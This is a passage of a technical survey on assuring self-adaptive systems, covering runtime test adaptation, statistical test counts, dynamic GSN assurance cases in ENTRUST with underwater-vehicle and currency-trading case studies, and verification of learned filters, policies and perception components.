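The relation has to suit the design. A controller that may accept any configuration within 5% of the lowest cost could legitimately choose a slightly more expensive one the second time, so testers must allow the cost to rise by up to 5%. Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes, so a controller that never considers sensor 1 could pass this test every time.

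Testers can combine such relations with search, as *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) does for autonomous driving systems.

### Tests that change during operation

A test written before deployment may no longer make sense after an adaptation. Fredericks (2015), in *Mitigating Uncertainty at Design Time and Run Time to Address Assurance*, proposes a second loop, MAPE-T, that manages the tests. The loop monitors the system and its environment, determines which tests are relevant, schedules them for when the system can spare the computing power, and runs them.

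Two programs put this into practice. Proteus chooses which tests to run in each configuration and sets aside those that have passed until the configuration changes. Veritas adjusts the expected values in individual tests. It compares each result with a utility function for the same requirement:

| Test | Utility function | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Requirement satisfied | None needed |
| Fails | Requirement violated | Adapt the system |
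| Passes | Requirement violated | Adapt the system and the test |
| Fails | Requirement satisfied | Adapt the test |

Veritas adapts a test by making a slightly altered copy, running both versions and keeping the one that better fits the current conditions. In one of Fredericks's examples, a robotic vacuum cleaner must keep its battery above 10%. While the robot is trying to return to its charger, Veritas lowers the threshold to 5%, the lowest value that engineers have declared safe. Veritas is not allowed to alter tests of safety requirements.

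Fredericks evaluated both programs on a simulated vacuum cleaner with 72 tests, 17 of them for safety, in 50 trials. Proteus significantly reduced the number of irrelevant tests and of results that contradicted the utility functions. Veritas produced a statistically significant improvement in how well the tests fitted their conditions, but the average scores with and without it were both close to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding Veritas to Proteus did not significantly reduce the number of irrelevant tests further. Fredericks (2018) later found, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing*, that the size of Veritas's alterations made no significant difference.

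Adjusting a test to match the system's behaviour also weakens it as evidence. If Veritas is allowed to lower the battery threshold to 5%, a pass shows only that the battery stayed above 5%. The method relies on the utility functions being correct, which Fredericks assumes. If one of them wrongly indicates that a requirement is satisfied, Veritas may relax a test that had correctly failed.

### Testing in the field

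Field testing takes place under real conditions of use, often on the deployed system, so testers don't have to imagine the environment. However, a test can disturb the system or use resources it needs. Switching the underwater vehicle's sensor 1 off and on to see how the controller responds would use 12 joules and interrupt the sensor's measurements.

Testers can reduce the disturbance to a running system by recording real inputs and replaying them to a copy. Fredericks describes a tool called DiCE that copies the current state of a distributed system and explores how the copy would react to different inputs. The copy includes whatever the system has learned or stored so far. DiCE's developers used it to find errors in how networks exchange internet routes. These errors could send traffic to the wrong place.

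Even under real conditions, testers still have to work out which situations to try next and what the right response would be. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) similarly criticizes online testing, in which failed tests prompt the system to adapt, for still depending on complete knowledge of the operational scenario.

### How many tests without a failure are enough

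Suppose engineers test how the underwater vehicle responds to a command to stop. Each command is a demand, and the vehicle fails if it doesn't stop within a set distance. If it fails with probability p, it passes n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need enough demands that a vehicle with p = 0.001 would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

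0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 demands without a failure, which take about 50 hours at one minute each. Repeating the tests for all 147 configurations takes 440,265 demands, or about 306 days. The 95% confidence still applies to each configuration separately. For 95% confidence in all 147 results at once, each configuration needs 7,983 demands, which makes about 1.17 million in total.

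A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 demands per configuration instead of 2,995. If developers fix the fault, they have changed the software, so strictly they have to start counting demands again from zero.

The calculation assumes that the demands are independent, occur in the same proportions as in service, and come with a reliable way to detect failures. Loki and WPgen select environments that are unusual or difficult, so those environments are useful for finding faults but don't count towards the 2,995 demands.

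*Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* applies statistical reasoning to measured performance. One of its methods, scenario theory, can derive a guarantee from the worst result in a set of random tests. In the simplest case, after 2,995 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 future runs will be worse than the worst so far, without having set a pass mark beforehand. The paper compares scenario theory with other statistical methods in experiments on three adaptive applications, including a medical service and a video encoder, and examines how confidence depends on the amount of data.

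Engineers could also test the adaptive system as a whole, with the controller choosing configurations as it would in service. That would take only 2,995 demands in total, but it could miss a dangerous configuration. If the controller used one configuration for 1 demand in 2,000, that configuration could fail every time and the overall failure rate would still be within the limit, provided the others were reliable. If conditions then changed so that the controller used it for 1 demand in 20, the vehicle would fail at least 1 demand in 20.

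### When evidence survives a change

Proteus reruns every relevant test after the configuration changes. Engineers can skip some of these tests if they can show why a result from one configuration should apply to another.

Testers might show that one configuration is the hardest case. If the vehicle always needs more distance to stop from a higher speed, tests at the top speed of 5 metres per second also cover the 20 lower speeds. Testing each of the seven sensor combinations only at top speed would then take 20,965 demands instead of 440,265. But the hardest case depends on the requirement, and for the energy limit it is the lowest speed.

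Engineers can also limit how much difference a change makes. Suppose configurations A and B respond identically to all but a fraction q of demands. B can fail only where A fails or where their responses differ, so

p_B ≤ p_A + q

If q is at most 0.0005, engineers can show that B fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands by showing that A fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000. That takes 5,990 failure-free demands on A and none on B. This saves a lot of testing if A can stand in for many configurations, but engineers must establish q from the design, because measuring it by giving both configurations the same inputs would take another 5,990 comparisons for each new configuration. Testers can make these comparisons without knowing the right response, however, since they only need to see whether the two responses match.

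A similar limit applies when the environment changes and the system doesn't. If no kind of demand becomes more than three times as common as before, the failure rate can at most triple, so a rate below 1 in 1,000 stays below 3 in 1,000. If a new kind of demand appears, the old tests set no limit on how often the system will fail.

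## Assurance cases that are updated at runtime

For an underwater vehicle, engineers might have test results, a proof about the controller, and a Markov chain that the controller recalculates at sea. When a sensor slows down, only some of this evidence still holds, so the assurance case needs to record which evidence supports which claim.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, publishes the standard, which defines six main elements:

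| Element | Meaning | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The vehicle meets R1 |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Take each requirement in turn |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The model checker's result for R1 |
| Context | The scope of a claim | Sensors 2 and 3 on, speed 2.8 metres per second |
| Assumption | A statement deliberately left without support | The sensors fail independently |
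| Justification | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | The customer specified these requirements |

Arrows link each goal to whatever supports it. They can't form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. If goals G2 and G3 support G1, the author is asserting that their truth is enough to establish G1. An assumption attached to a goal applies to everything below it, so one false assumption can undermine a whole branch.

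SCSC stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram mainly helps readers see and challenge each step.

GSN also has patterns, which are reusable arguments with slots for the details of a particular system. Engineers normally fill all the slots before release, but for self-adaptive software they can leave some for the controller to fill at runtime.

### From static to dynamic safety cases

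The assurance argument for a self-adaptive system depends on the system's configuration, so it may need revising even when everything is working as intended. Engineers use traditional, static assurance cases to establish enough confidence to put a system into service, and don't expect to revise them often. According to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), the traditional attitude is that an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with. That attitude is reasonable when the system and its surroundings stay the same, since a revision then means that somebody made a mistake.

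Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), which uses an example from aviation. The aim is to manage safety proactively throughout a system's life instead of waiting for an accident to expose a weak argument. The process includes identifying where the argument is uncertain, then using operational data to update confidence in the affected claims.

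### The seven stages of ENTRUST

Habli also worked on ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu and colleagues developed for building a self-adaptive system and its assurance case together. It combines dynamic safety cases with directly executed controller models and probabilistic model checking at runtime. ENTRUST allows a choice of tools. In the version that Calinescu and colleagues built, the stages are:

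| Stage | What happens | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the models | Engineers adapt templates for the MAPE automata and write Markov chains with the unknown values left blank | With tools |
| 2. Verify the controller | UPPAAL checks nine general properties and any requirement that concerns only the controller | With tools |
| 3. Fill in part of the argument | Engineers enter the results of stage 2 in a GSN pattern | By hand |
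| 4. Assemble the controller | Engineers connect the automata, virtual machine and model checker to the sensors and effectors | By hand |
| 5. Deploy the system | Engineers install it and choose a starting configuration | By hand |
| 6. Adapt | The controller estimates the missing values, checks configurations and switches if necessary | Automatically |
| 7. Complete the argument | The controller's software enters the new results in the remaining slots | Automatically |

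The top claim in the pattern is that the system satisfies its requirements at all times. It rests on the smaller claims that the current configuration satisfies the requirements and that the controller will move to a suitable configuration if something changes. A further branch supports the claim that adaptation doesn't introduce errors such as deadlock.

For the vehicle, the evidence becomes available at different times:

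| Claim or detail | When settled | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never gets stuck and carries out its plans | Before deployment | Model checking in UPPAAL |
| R4: zero speed if time runs out | Before deployment | Model checking in UPPAAL |
| The virtual machine and model checkers work | Before deployment, and reusable for other systems | Tests and a record of successful use |
| The vehicle obeys the controller's commands | Before deployment, outside ENTRUST | Traditional assurance |
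| The current sensors and speed | At runtime | The controller's choice |
| R1, R2 and R3: throughput, energy and cost | At runtime | Probabilistic model checking in PRISM |

The argument is still incomplete at launch. The vehicle is a non-adaptive system until the MAPE loop has run once, so its starting configuration needs a separate argument. Calinescu and colleagues start the vehicle at zero speed with all sensors off, which already satisfies R4.

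### Completing the argument after a sensor slows down

In one simulated mission, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slows from 4 measurements per second to 1. This reduces the two sensors' combined total from about 29 measurements per 10 metres to about 18. R1 requires 20 accurate measurements over that distance, so this configuration would violate it even if every measurement were accurate. Calinescu and colleagues calculated that only 13 would be.

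The controller responds as follows:

1. It enters the new rate in the Markov chain for sensor 3.
2. PRISM calculates the accurate measurements, energy use and cost for all 147 configurations.
3. The controller discards the configurations that violate R1 or R2 and picks the cheapest of the rest, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.
4. It switches sensor 1 on, then switches sensor 3 off, and finally changes the speed.
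5. The software enters the new configuration and the results for R1, R2 and R3 in the argument.

Excluding the energy for switching, the new configuration uses about 77 joules per 10 metres, below R2's limit of 120. With the weights from the earlier example, its cost is 77 + 200/3.2, or about 139. The vehicle could instead have kept sensors 2 and 3 and slowed to 1.8 metres per second. If about 73% of their measurements were still accurate, it would have met R1 using 65 joules per 10 metres, but the lower speed would have raised the cost to about 176.

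The system stores every version of the argument with its evidence, so an auditor can later find out why the vehicle switched to sensor 1. In human-supervised systems, an operator could also read the argument before approving a major change.

Over 35 simulated minutes, the vehicle adapted to several such failures and recoveries. While sensors 2 and 3 were both degraded, it used sensor 1 alone at 2.1 metres per second and occasionally switched the others on briefly to check whether they had recovered. A vehicle that kept its original configuration would have collected only 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres during that period.

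Calinescu and colleagues also ran 120 experiments on vehicles with three to six sensors, using random energy figures and cost weights. The controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise set the speed to zero.

### The currency-trading system and the cost of checking

The second case study is based on software that a European currency brokerage uses. It combines six services, such as one that monitors exchange rates and one that places orders. At least 90% of runs must succeed, the total response time must be at most 5 seconds, and the cost must be as low as possible. If the controller can't find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change, the system skips the order, so that it never trades on stale data.

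The prototype could choose between two providers for each of six services, which gives 64 configurations. In one test, the success rate of the cheaper exchange-rate provider fell from 97.6% to 90%, so the controller replaced it with a provider that succeeded 99.5% of the time. The gain in reliability allowed the controller to also switch to an economic news analysis service that was slightly less reliable but took 0.7 seconds instead of 1.6.

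Such interactions are a good reason to recheck whole configurations. If the controller had considered only the service that got worse, it would have missed the second change. The software also has to complete the argument again, because the two replacements together change the results for reliability, response time and cost.

Before deployment, UPPAAL typically took several minutes, and always less than 12, to verify each general property of either controller. At runtime, checking all the configurations on a laptop took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. The trading system's limit is also 2 seconds, so a slower computer could trigger the fallback even when a suitable configuration existed.

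Calinescu and colleagues found that checking time grows exponentially with system size, so larger systems quickly exceed these limits. Each extra sensor roughly doubles the number of configurations, so a vehicle with six sensors has 63 × 21 = 1,323. A trading system with five providers for each of six services has 5⁶ = 15,625, and checking them all at 30 milliseconds each would take nearly 8 minutes. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

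Faster checking methods could raise that limit. For a similar vehicle, caching and look-ahead cut the average time to choose a configuration more than tenfold in many scenarios. Solano and colleagues took 0.02 seconds to evaluate the formulas they had prepared for their patient-monitoring network. A controller could use such results to fill the same slots, as long as the formulas still matched the system's structure.

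### What the two case studies assume

The approach of Calinescu and colleagues needs correct requirements, a correct managed system, and Markov chains that describe the system accurately enough. Their pattern has places for all these claims, but engineers have to support them by other means. Calinescu and colleagues leave one such claim undeveloped, namely that engineers have identified the ways the system can fail.

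Both systems were prototypes. The vehicle was simulated, and the trading services ran on one computer with artificial failures. Calinescu and colleagues built the systems, chose the changes and judged the resulting assurance cases themselves. They based the trading requirements on close work with a currency expert, and some industrial partners were using ENTRUST to plan future projects. But no regulator had reviewed the cases, and Calinescu and colleagues accepted that they first needed evidence from real use.

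The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a controller can choose a configuration and document its choice automatically, but much less evidence that an independent assessor would accept the finished argument.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Filling slots is enough when a change affects only the values that engineers left open, such as sensor 3's new rate. But if the fishing net from the earlier example halved the vehicle's speed and the controller did not detect the change, the result for R2 in the argument would still be 77 joules per 10 metres while the vehicle used 154. The argument's conclusion would then be false even though every slot was filled.

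The mistake here is in the claim that the models are accurate, a part of the argument that engineers completed before launch. The system would need a monitor that withdraws this claim when the actual speed differs from the ordered speed.

An assurance argument can be faulty even when every supporting claim is true. The top claim in the ENTRUST pattern is that the system satisfies its requirements "at all times", but the supporting claims don't quite establish this. While the controller is looking for a new configuration, the vehicle may be collecting too few accurate measurements. R4 limits the search to 2 seconds but doesn't ensure that R1 holds during that time. No new evidence can fix this, so the engineers would have to weaken the top claim, for example by allowing a short interruption after each change.

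The usual checks can miss this kind of error. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) summarises the test in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products: an argument is valid if evidence supports all its claims and that evidence is factual and objective. A program can check much of this. It is harder to check whether the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, especially if the argument is in ordinary English.

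### Reopening claims and repairing arguments

When an assumption fails, a system can more safely reopen the claims that depend on it than try to write a new argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues include this step in their 2025 framework, which covers development, operation and later changes to the system. During operation, monitors would track the assumptions and a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption failed or a score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the system would mark the claim as reopened and attach the relevant log. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence according to its cost and the risk.

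This would improve on ENTRUST in the case of the vehicle caught in a net, provided that someone had chosen to monitor the vehicle's actual speed. However, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used during development. Their software reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves a file of formal properties, then regenerates a GSN argument with one claim for each property. They tried it on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Engineers still have to insert the markers for later monitoring by hand, and the monitors are future work.

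Regenerating the argument avoids copying errors, but it doesn't reveal missing properties. The top claim in the generated argument is only that the listed properties hold. If nobody wrote a property about the robot blocking an emergency exit, the argument would still look complete.

Other researchers try to find the parts of an argument that a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) points out that this is laborious and error-prone when the argument is informal. With a formal argument, software can work out which claims still hold after engineers revise the model of the system. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* divides the safety case into connected modules and also checks design-time assumptions during operation. If a vehicle replaced a sensor, the system might need to reassess only that sensor's module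 and the modules that rely on it.

Some proposals change the argument automatically. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention work by Dong and colleagues in which software modifies a safety case when it detects a hazard. A cautious version could choose among branches that people had reviewed in advance. For example, if the speed sensor failed, the argument for R2 could switch to a branch that assumes the lowest possible speed.

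Letting software write new branches of the argument is riskier, because it can easily repair an argument by weakening the claims. If the vehicle collected only 13 accurate measurements, a program could make the argument hold again by lowering the requirement from 20 to 13. A repair tool therefore needs firm limits. For instance, it could be allowed to replace evidence or restrict the conditions of use, but not to change the requirements or safety limits. Even then, engineers would need evidence that the tool's new reasoning was sound.

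### Measuring confidence in a claim

Some researchers attach a number to each claim and raise or lower it based on operational data, instead of making an all-or-nothing decision about whether to reopen the claim. In work related to dynamic safety cases, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects safety measurements to the risk model behind the case. New event counts update the probabilities in the model, so engineers can reassess the overall risk and detect drift.

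Herd and Heinemann work with the claims directly. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, these are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. While the car drives, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

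Suppose three of the ten frames are violations. Adding 7 favourable and 3 unfavourable observations to the test results would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because the earlier observations far outnumber the new ones. Herd and Heinemann therefore start with some extra uncertainty to reflect doubts about the test data, and add an immediate penalty that moves belief to disbelief. For this window, disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. If the penalty moved a quarter of the belief, belief would fall to about 0.72. Confidence then recovers slowly if no more violations occur.

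With this penalty, Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from standard Bayesian updating. The score reacts quickly as a result, but it is not simply the probability that the claim is true. Someone still has to decide what score should trigger action. Herd and Heinemann suggest waiting until a drop has lasted for a set period, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth.

The method was tested only in simulation, where the monitor has the position of every cone. On a real road, it would not have those positions to check for missed cones. It would need a substitute measure, such as disagreement between the car's camera and another sensor, and that measure would need its own supporting evidence. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although one badly placed barrier could hide cones in many of them.

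Scores like these can show that confidence in a claim is falling, but they don't correct the reasoning that connects it to other claims. In the ENTRUST example, the top claim would still be too strong even if confidence in the two supporting claims rose.

### Confirmation bias and human review

People who write an assurance case usually start from the claim they want to establish. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. SCSC considers it essential to review arguments critically during writing, approval and maintenance to remove potential bias. It particularly recommends a dialectic approach, in which reviewers raise counter-arguments and the writers answer them.

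Engineers often call such an objection a defeater. For the vehicle, one defeater might be "the actual speed may be lower than the ordered speed". *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about characterising and managing defeaters in safety cases. Engineers can also turn some defeaters into monitors. Herd and Heinemann describe work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which engineers list possible challenges to each claim and decide what operational data would support those challenges. The system then collects evidence both for and against its own safety case.

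ENTRUST reduces one kind of bias, because PRISM applies the same test to every configuration and the controller discards those that fail. But engineers still choose the models and requirements, and the runtime slots are for results that support the chosen configuration. The pattern would be more robust with a slot for measurements that contradict the prediction, such as an energy reading of 154 joules when the model predicted 77.

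Human review is hard to fit into runtime updates. ENTRUST can complete a new argument within seconds, but the vehicle's operators can only review the pattern and the permitted changes before a mission and examine the stored versions afterwards. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that systems may change too quickly for manual maintenance when the changes come from AI-generated code, new tools or model updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a supplier may also update the underlying model without notice.

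*LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review GSN arguments automatically. Such a model might detect a missing link or a vague claim, but it would need information about the sea as well as the notation to identify that a net could slow the vehicle. If a language model also helped to write the argument, the reviewing model might miss the same flaws.

A poorly maintained assurance case can do more harm than having none. Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, observe that the effort of keeping cases up to date puts developers off, or leads to badly managed cases that create false confidence. Automatic updating reduces the effort, but it could increase false confidence if readers assume that somebody has checked an argument because it has a recent date.

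A more basic doubt is whether assurance cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified them with theories of argument and plausible, common-sense reasons. Neither shows how often a safety case has prevented an accident that ordinary testing and inspection would not have prevented. For dynamic cases, researchers could at least run a narrower test by planting faults in the models, requirements and reasoning of a case like the vehicle's, then counting how many independent reviewers find with and without the runtime updates.

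## When the adaptation logic is learned

Developers increasingly train parts of a controller on data instead of programming them. The harm a mistake can do depends on which part is learned. A learned filter only predicts which configurations are worth checking, while a learned policy chooses the adaptation itself. Learned perception turns camera images and other raw data into the description of the world that the controller acts on, so its mistakes can cause even a verified controller to act wrongly.

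### Filtering configurations before verification

DeltaIoT's controller has time to verify all 216 configurations, but controllers of larger systems often don't have time to verify all of theirs. A learned filter predicts from the current conditions which configurations will probably meet the requirements, and the controller verifies only those.

Suppose such a filter kept ten of the underwater vehicle's 147 configurations. Any configuration the controller chose would still have passed the usual R1 (throughput) and R2 (energy) checks, so a bad prediction couldn't put an unacceptable configuration into service. But R3 requires the lowest-cost configuration among all 147, and the controller would have checked only ten. The filter might even discard every acceptable configuration. The controller would then stop the vehicle under R4, which would be safe but unnecessary.

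*Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (Quin, Weyns and Gheibi, 2023) measures such losses for its filter, ML2ASR+, on a simulation of DeltaIoT and on a simulated smartwatch health service that can divide its requests among providers in 13,500 ways. Verifying all 13,500 takes about two hours, but the controller has only 30 minutes. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) tests DLASeR+ on DeltaIoT and on a larger version with 37 motes. DLASeR+ uses a neural network to rank the configurations, and the controller verifies them in order until one meets the limits. If none does, the controller uses a fallback.

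In the tests below, the controller had to keep two quantities within limits and minimise a third:

| Filter and system | Configurations | Share removed or left unchecked | Time saved | Loss compared with checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2ASR+, DeltaIoT, keeping up to 25 | 216 | 88.5% | 90.8% | 0.06% more energy |
| ML2ASR+, DeltaIoT, keeping up to 10 | 216 | 95.4% | 96.4% | 0.16% more energy, limits missed in 7 more cycles |
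| ML2ASR+, health service, keeping up to 1,000 | 13,500 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 1.4 units of cost |
| ML2ASR+, health service, keeping up to 100 | 13,500 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.7 units of cost |
| DLASeR+, DeltaIoT | 216 | 95.7% | 90.7% | 0.24% more energy |
| DLASeR+, larger network | 4,096 | 99.5% | 94.5% | 0.05% more energy |

Quin and colleagues call the losses negligible. The energy figures support that, but they also reflect how similar DeltaIoT's configurations are. Even a random selection used only 0.6% more energy than the best configurations, although it missed a limit in 28 of 300 cycles, compared with 12 for the filter. In the health service, the loss of 2.7 units was roughly a tenth of the average cost of around 25. DLASeR+ had a proportionally similar loss when the larger network had to minimise packet loss instead of energy, with median packet loss rising from 6.33% to 6.95%.

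Both filters keep learning from the verifier's results. A configuration that a filter rejects produces no result, so a wrong rejection could last indefinitely. To prevent this, the controller verifies a random 5% of the configurations it would otherwise skip. The next check of a wrongly rejected configuration comes after 20 cycles on average, which is over three hours on DeltaIoT's 9.5-minute cycle. The verifier's results come from a model of the network, so if that model drifts from the real network, the filters learn its errors.

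Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021) derived a theoretical limit on the loss in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*. Their filter uses linear regression and keeps every configuration whose predicted value is below a cutoff C. Let e be the expected prediction error, b the best predicted value, and n the number of configurations whose true value is within e of the best. Each of these near-best configurations survives the filter with a probability of at least

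p = (C − b) / 2e

so at least one survives with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the value is packet loss, the cutoff is 10%, the best prediction is 7%, the expected error is 5 percentage points, and 25 configurations are near-best. Then p is 0.3, and at least one of the 25 almost certainly survives. With a cutoff of 8%, p drops to 0.1 and the probability to about 93%.

The full theorem adds the errors from statistical checking and from limited training data. It assumes that the training examples are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. The formula above also assumes that prediction errors are independent, but a filter that is wrong about one configuration is likely to be wrong about similar ones. In a test with 4,096 configurations, the gap between the best survivor's packet loss and the true best averaged 2.1 percentage points and reached 10.4 points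 in the worst cycle. Gheibi and colleagues report that these gaps were within the theoretical limit, but a gap of 10 points would be serious for a network that is allowed to lose at most 10% of its packets.

### Policies that choose the adaptation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The resulting policy maps current conditions directly to a configuration. Quin and colleagues note that this doesn't require a formal model of the system, which helps when nobody can build one. But without a model, the controller can't verify its choice in advance.

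A reward can also lead a policy to violate a requirement. Suppose developers train the vehicle's policy to minimise the cost in R3 plus a penalty of 50 for violating R1. In the earlier mission, after sensor 3 slowed down, the lowest-cost acceptable configuration had a cost of 139. Using sensor 2 alone at 4 metres per second takes only half the required measurements, but its cost is 24 + 200/4 = 74, or 124 with the penalty. Because 124 is less than 139, the policy would learn to violate R1.

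Once training ends, the policy is a fixed function, and engineers can check it against a model if they have one. If the vehicle's policy rounds each sensor's rate to one of 11 values, it has 11³ = 1,331 possible inputs and chooses one configuration for each. At 20 milliseconds per check, verifying every choice takes about 27 seconds, so engineers could do it before launch.

A neural network that takes exact measurements or images has too many possible inputs to list. Solvers such as Reluplex, which Gheibi and colleagues cite, instead prove properties for whole ranges of inputs. They might prove, for example, that a network never advises an aircraft to turn towards another one nearby. Such a proof covers a single decision, whereas safety usually depends on a series of decisions and on how the machine responds to them. Other tools, such as NNV, cited in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning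 and Verification* (2026), therefore analyse the network and the machine together. One such analysis, cited in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), found that an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, was unsafe.

If the policy keeps learning in service, each update creates a new function that the old proof doesn't cover. Even a small update could change any of the vehicle's 1,331 choices. One solution is to let a copy learn in the background while the verified version keeps controlling the vehicle, then recheck the choices that differ before switching. But a policy that learns by reinforcement has to try actions whose results aren't yet known, and the copy can't do that from the background. A shield can restrict these trials to safe actions, and the proof that it does so doesn't depend on the policy.

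### Language models as planners

A large language model can propose an adaptation from a written description of the situation, without training on the particular system. As with test scenarios, Zheng and colleagues would use foundation models only as assistants that suggest plans and do not control a machine directly. Other software would check the plans against explicit constraints. Their paper is a research agenda, so it offers arguments for this division of work, not success rates for a working planner.

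A plan that passes the check has the same kind of guarantee as a configuration that passes verification after a learned filter. The language model may still miss a better plan or fail to find an acceptable one. Asking for several plans helps less when they share the same errors. If each of five plans is acceptable with probability 0.8, all five fail about once in 3,000 attempts when their errors are independent, but once in five when the same error in interpreting the situation affects all five.

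The check also loses its value if the language model writes the requirement incorrectly. Suppose it translates R2 as a limit of 120 joules for each sensor instead of for all of them together. At 1 metre per second, sensors 2 and 3 use 96 and 84 joules per 10 metres, so the checker would approve a configuration that runs both and uses 180 joules. Zheng and colleagues suggest checking that generated specifications have consistent types and that some system could satisfy them, but this incorrect specification would pass both tests. They also suggest tracing each specification back to the original requirement, which could reveal the mistake.

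### Perception errors in the controller's model

DeepDECS is a method for designing controllers that rely on an imperfect classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present it in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. Engineers first model the system as a Markov chain, assuming perfect perception. DeepDECS measures the classifier's error rates on test data, adds them to the chain as transition probabilities, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements.

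One example is a mobile robot that must have at least a 90% probability of completing its journey without a collision. At each waypoint, a classifier predicts whether another robot is on a collision course. Suppose one is in 20% of cases, and the classifier misses 10% of those and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. If the classifier reports "clear", the controller drives the robot on. Otherwise, the robot waits, and the classifier then assesses a new situation.

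At each look, the robot drives into a collision with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and drives on safely with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The collision risk per waypoint is therefore 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%. Over four waypoints, the probability of a safe journey is 0.973⁴, or 89.6%, just short of the requirement.

DeepDECS can improve on this by using extra checks to separate trustworthy predictions from doubtful ones. For example, it can check whether the classifier's calibrated confidence is at least 80% and whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. Suppose three-quarters of the wrong "clear" reports fail these checks, but only a sixth of the correct ones do. If the controller also waits after a failed check, the two probabilities become 0.005 and 0.6, and the journey is safe with probability 96.7%, but the robot needs an average of 1.65 looks per waypoint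 instead of 1.35. DeepDECS produces a set of controllers with the best available trade-offs between safety and time.

These figures are reliable only if the test data represent real operating conditions. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025), the classifier at first missed 10 of 210 collision courses, or 4.8%, and PRISM calculated a safety probability of 93.5%. In data collected later, the classifier missed 1,200 of 1,300, or 92%, and the calculated safety probability for the same controller fell to 78.8%. The average time also fell, by about 5%, presumably because a robot that overlooks others stops for them less often. A monitor that tracked only delays would have shown an improvement.

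### Detecting that the data have changed

Engineers can measure error rates separately for each condition they foresee, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does. A controller could then use one set of rates by day and another at night. In unforeseen conditions, the system has to detect that its existing rates no longer apply.

Drift detection compares recent data with older data. Fan and Lin's monitor, for example, calculates the classifier's accuracy over the latest 1,000 cases. This requires knowing the correct answers, which a simulation can supply. When a real robot waits for another to pass, however, it may never be clear whether they would have collided. Some detectors therefore compare only the inputs, on the assumption that errors don't increase unless the inputs change. That assumption could fail if, for example, the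 other robots received new software that made them brake later, because the same positions and speeds would then lead to more collisions.

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ too much from the training data. It assumes that the classifier errs mainly on unfamiliar inputs, and that the detector's measure of similarity captures the differences that matter. It also offers little guidance on what to do after flagging an input. Fan and Lin deliberately trained their first classifier on cases from one small region of the possible inputs. A strict detector would have flagged nearly everything the robot met later, and the robot would hardly have moved if its controller had waited after every warning.

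Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction. Suppose engineers compare a robot's distance estimates with the true distances in 99 cases. To cover the next case with 90% probability, they use the 90th smallest error as the margin, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 1.8 metres, an estimate of 15 metres becomes a range of 13.2 to 16.8 metres.

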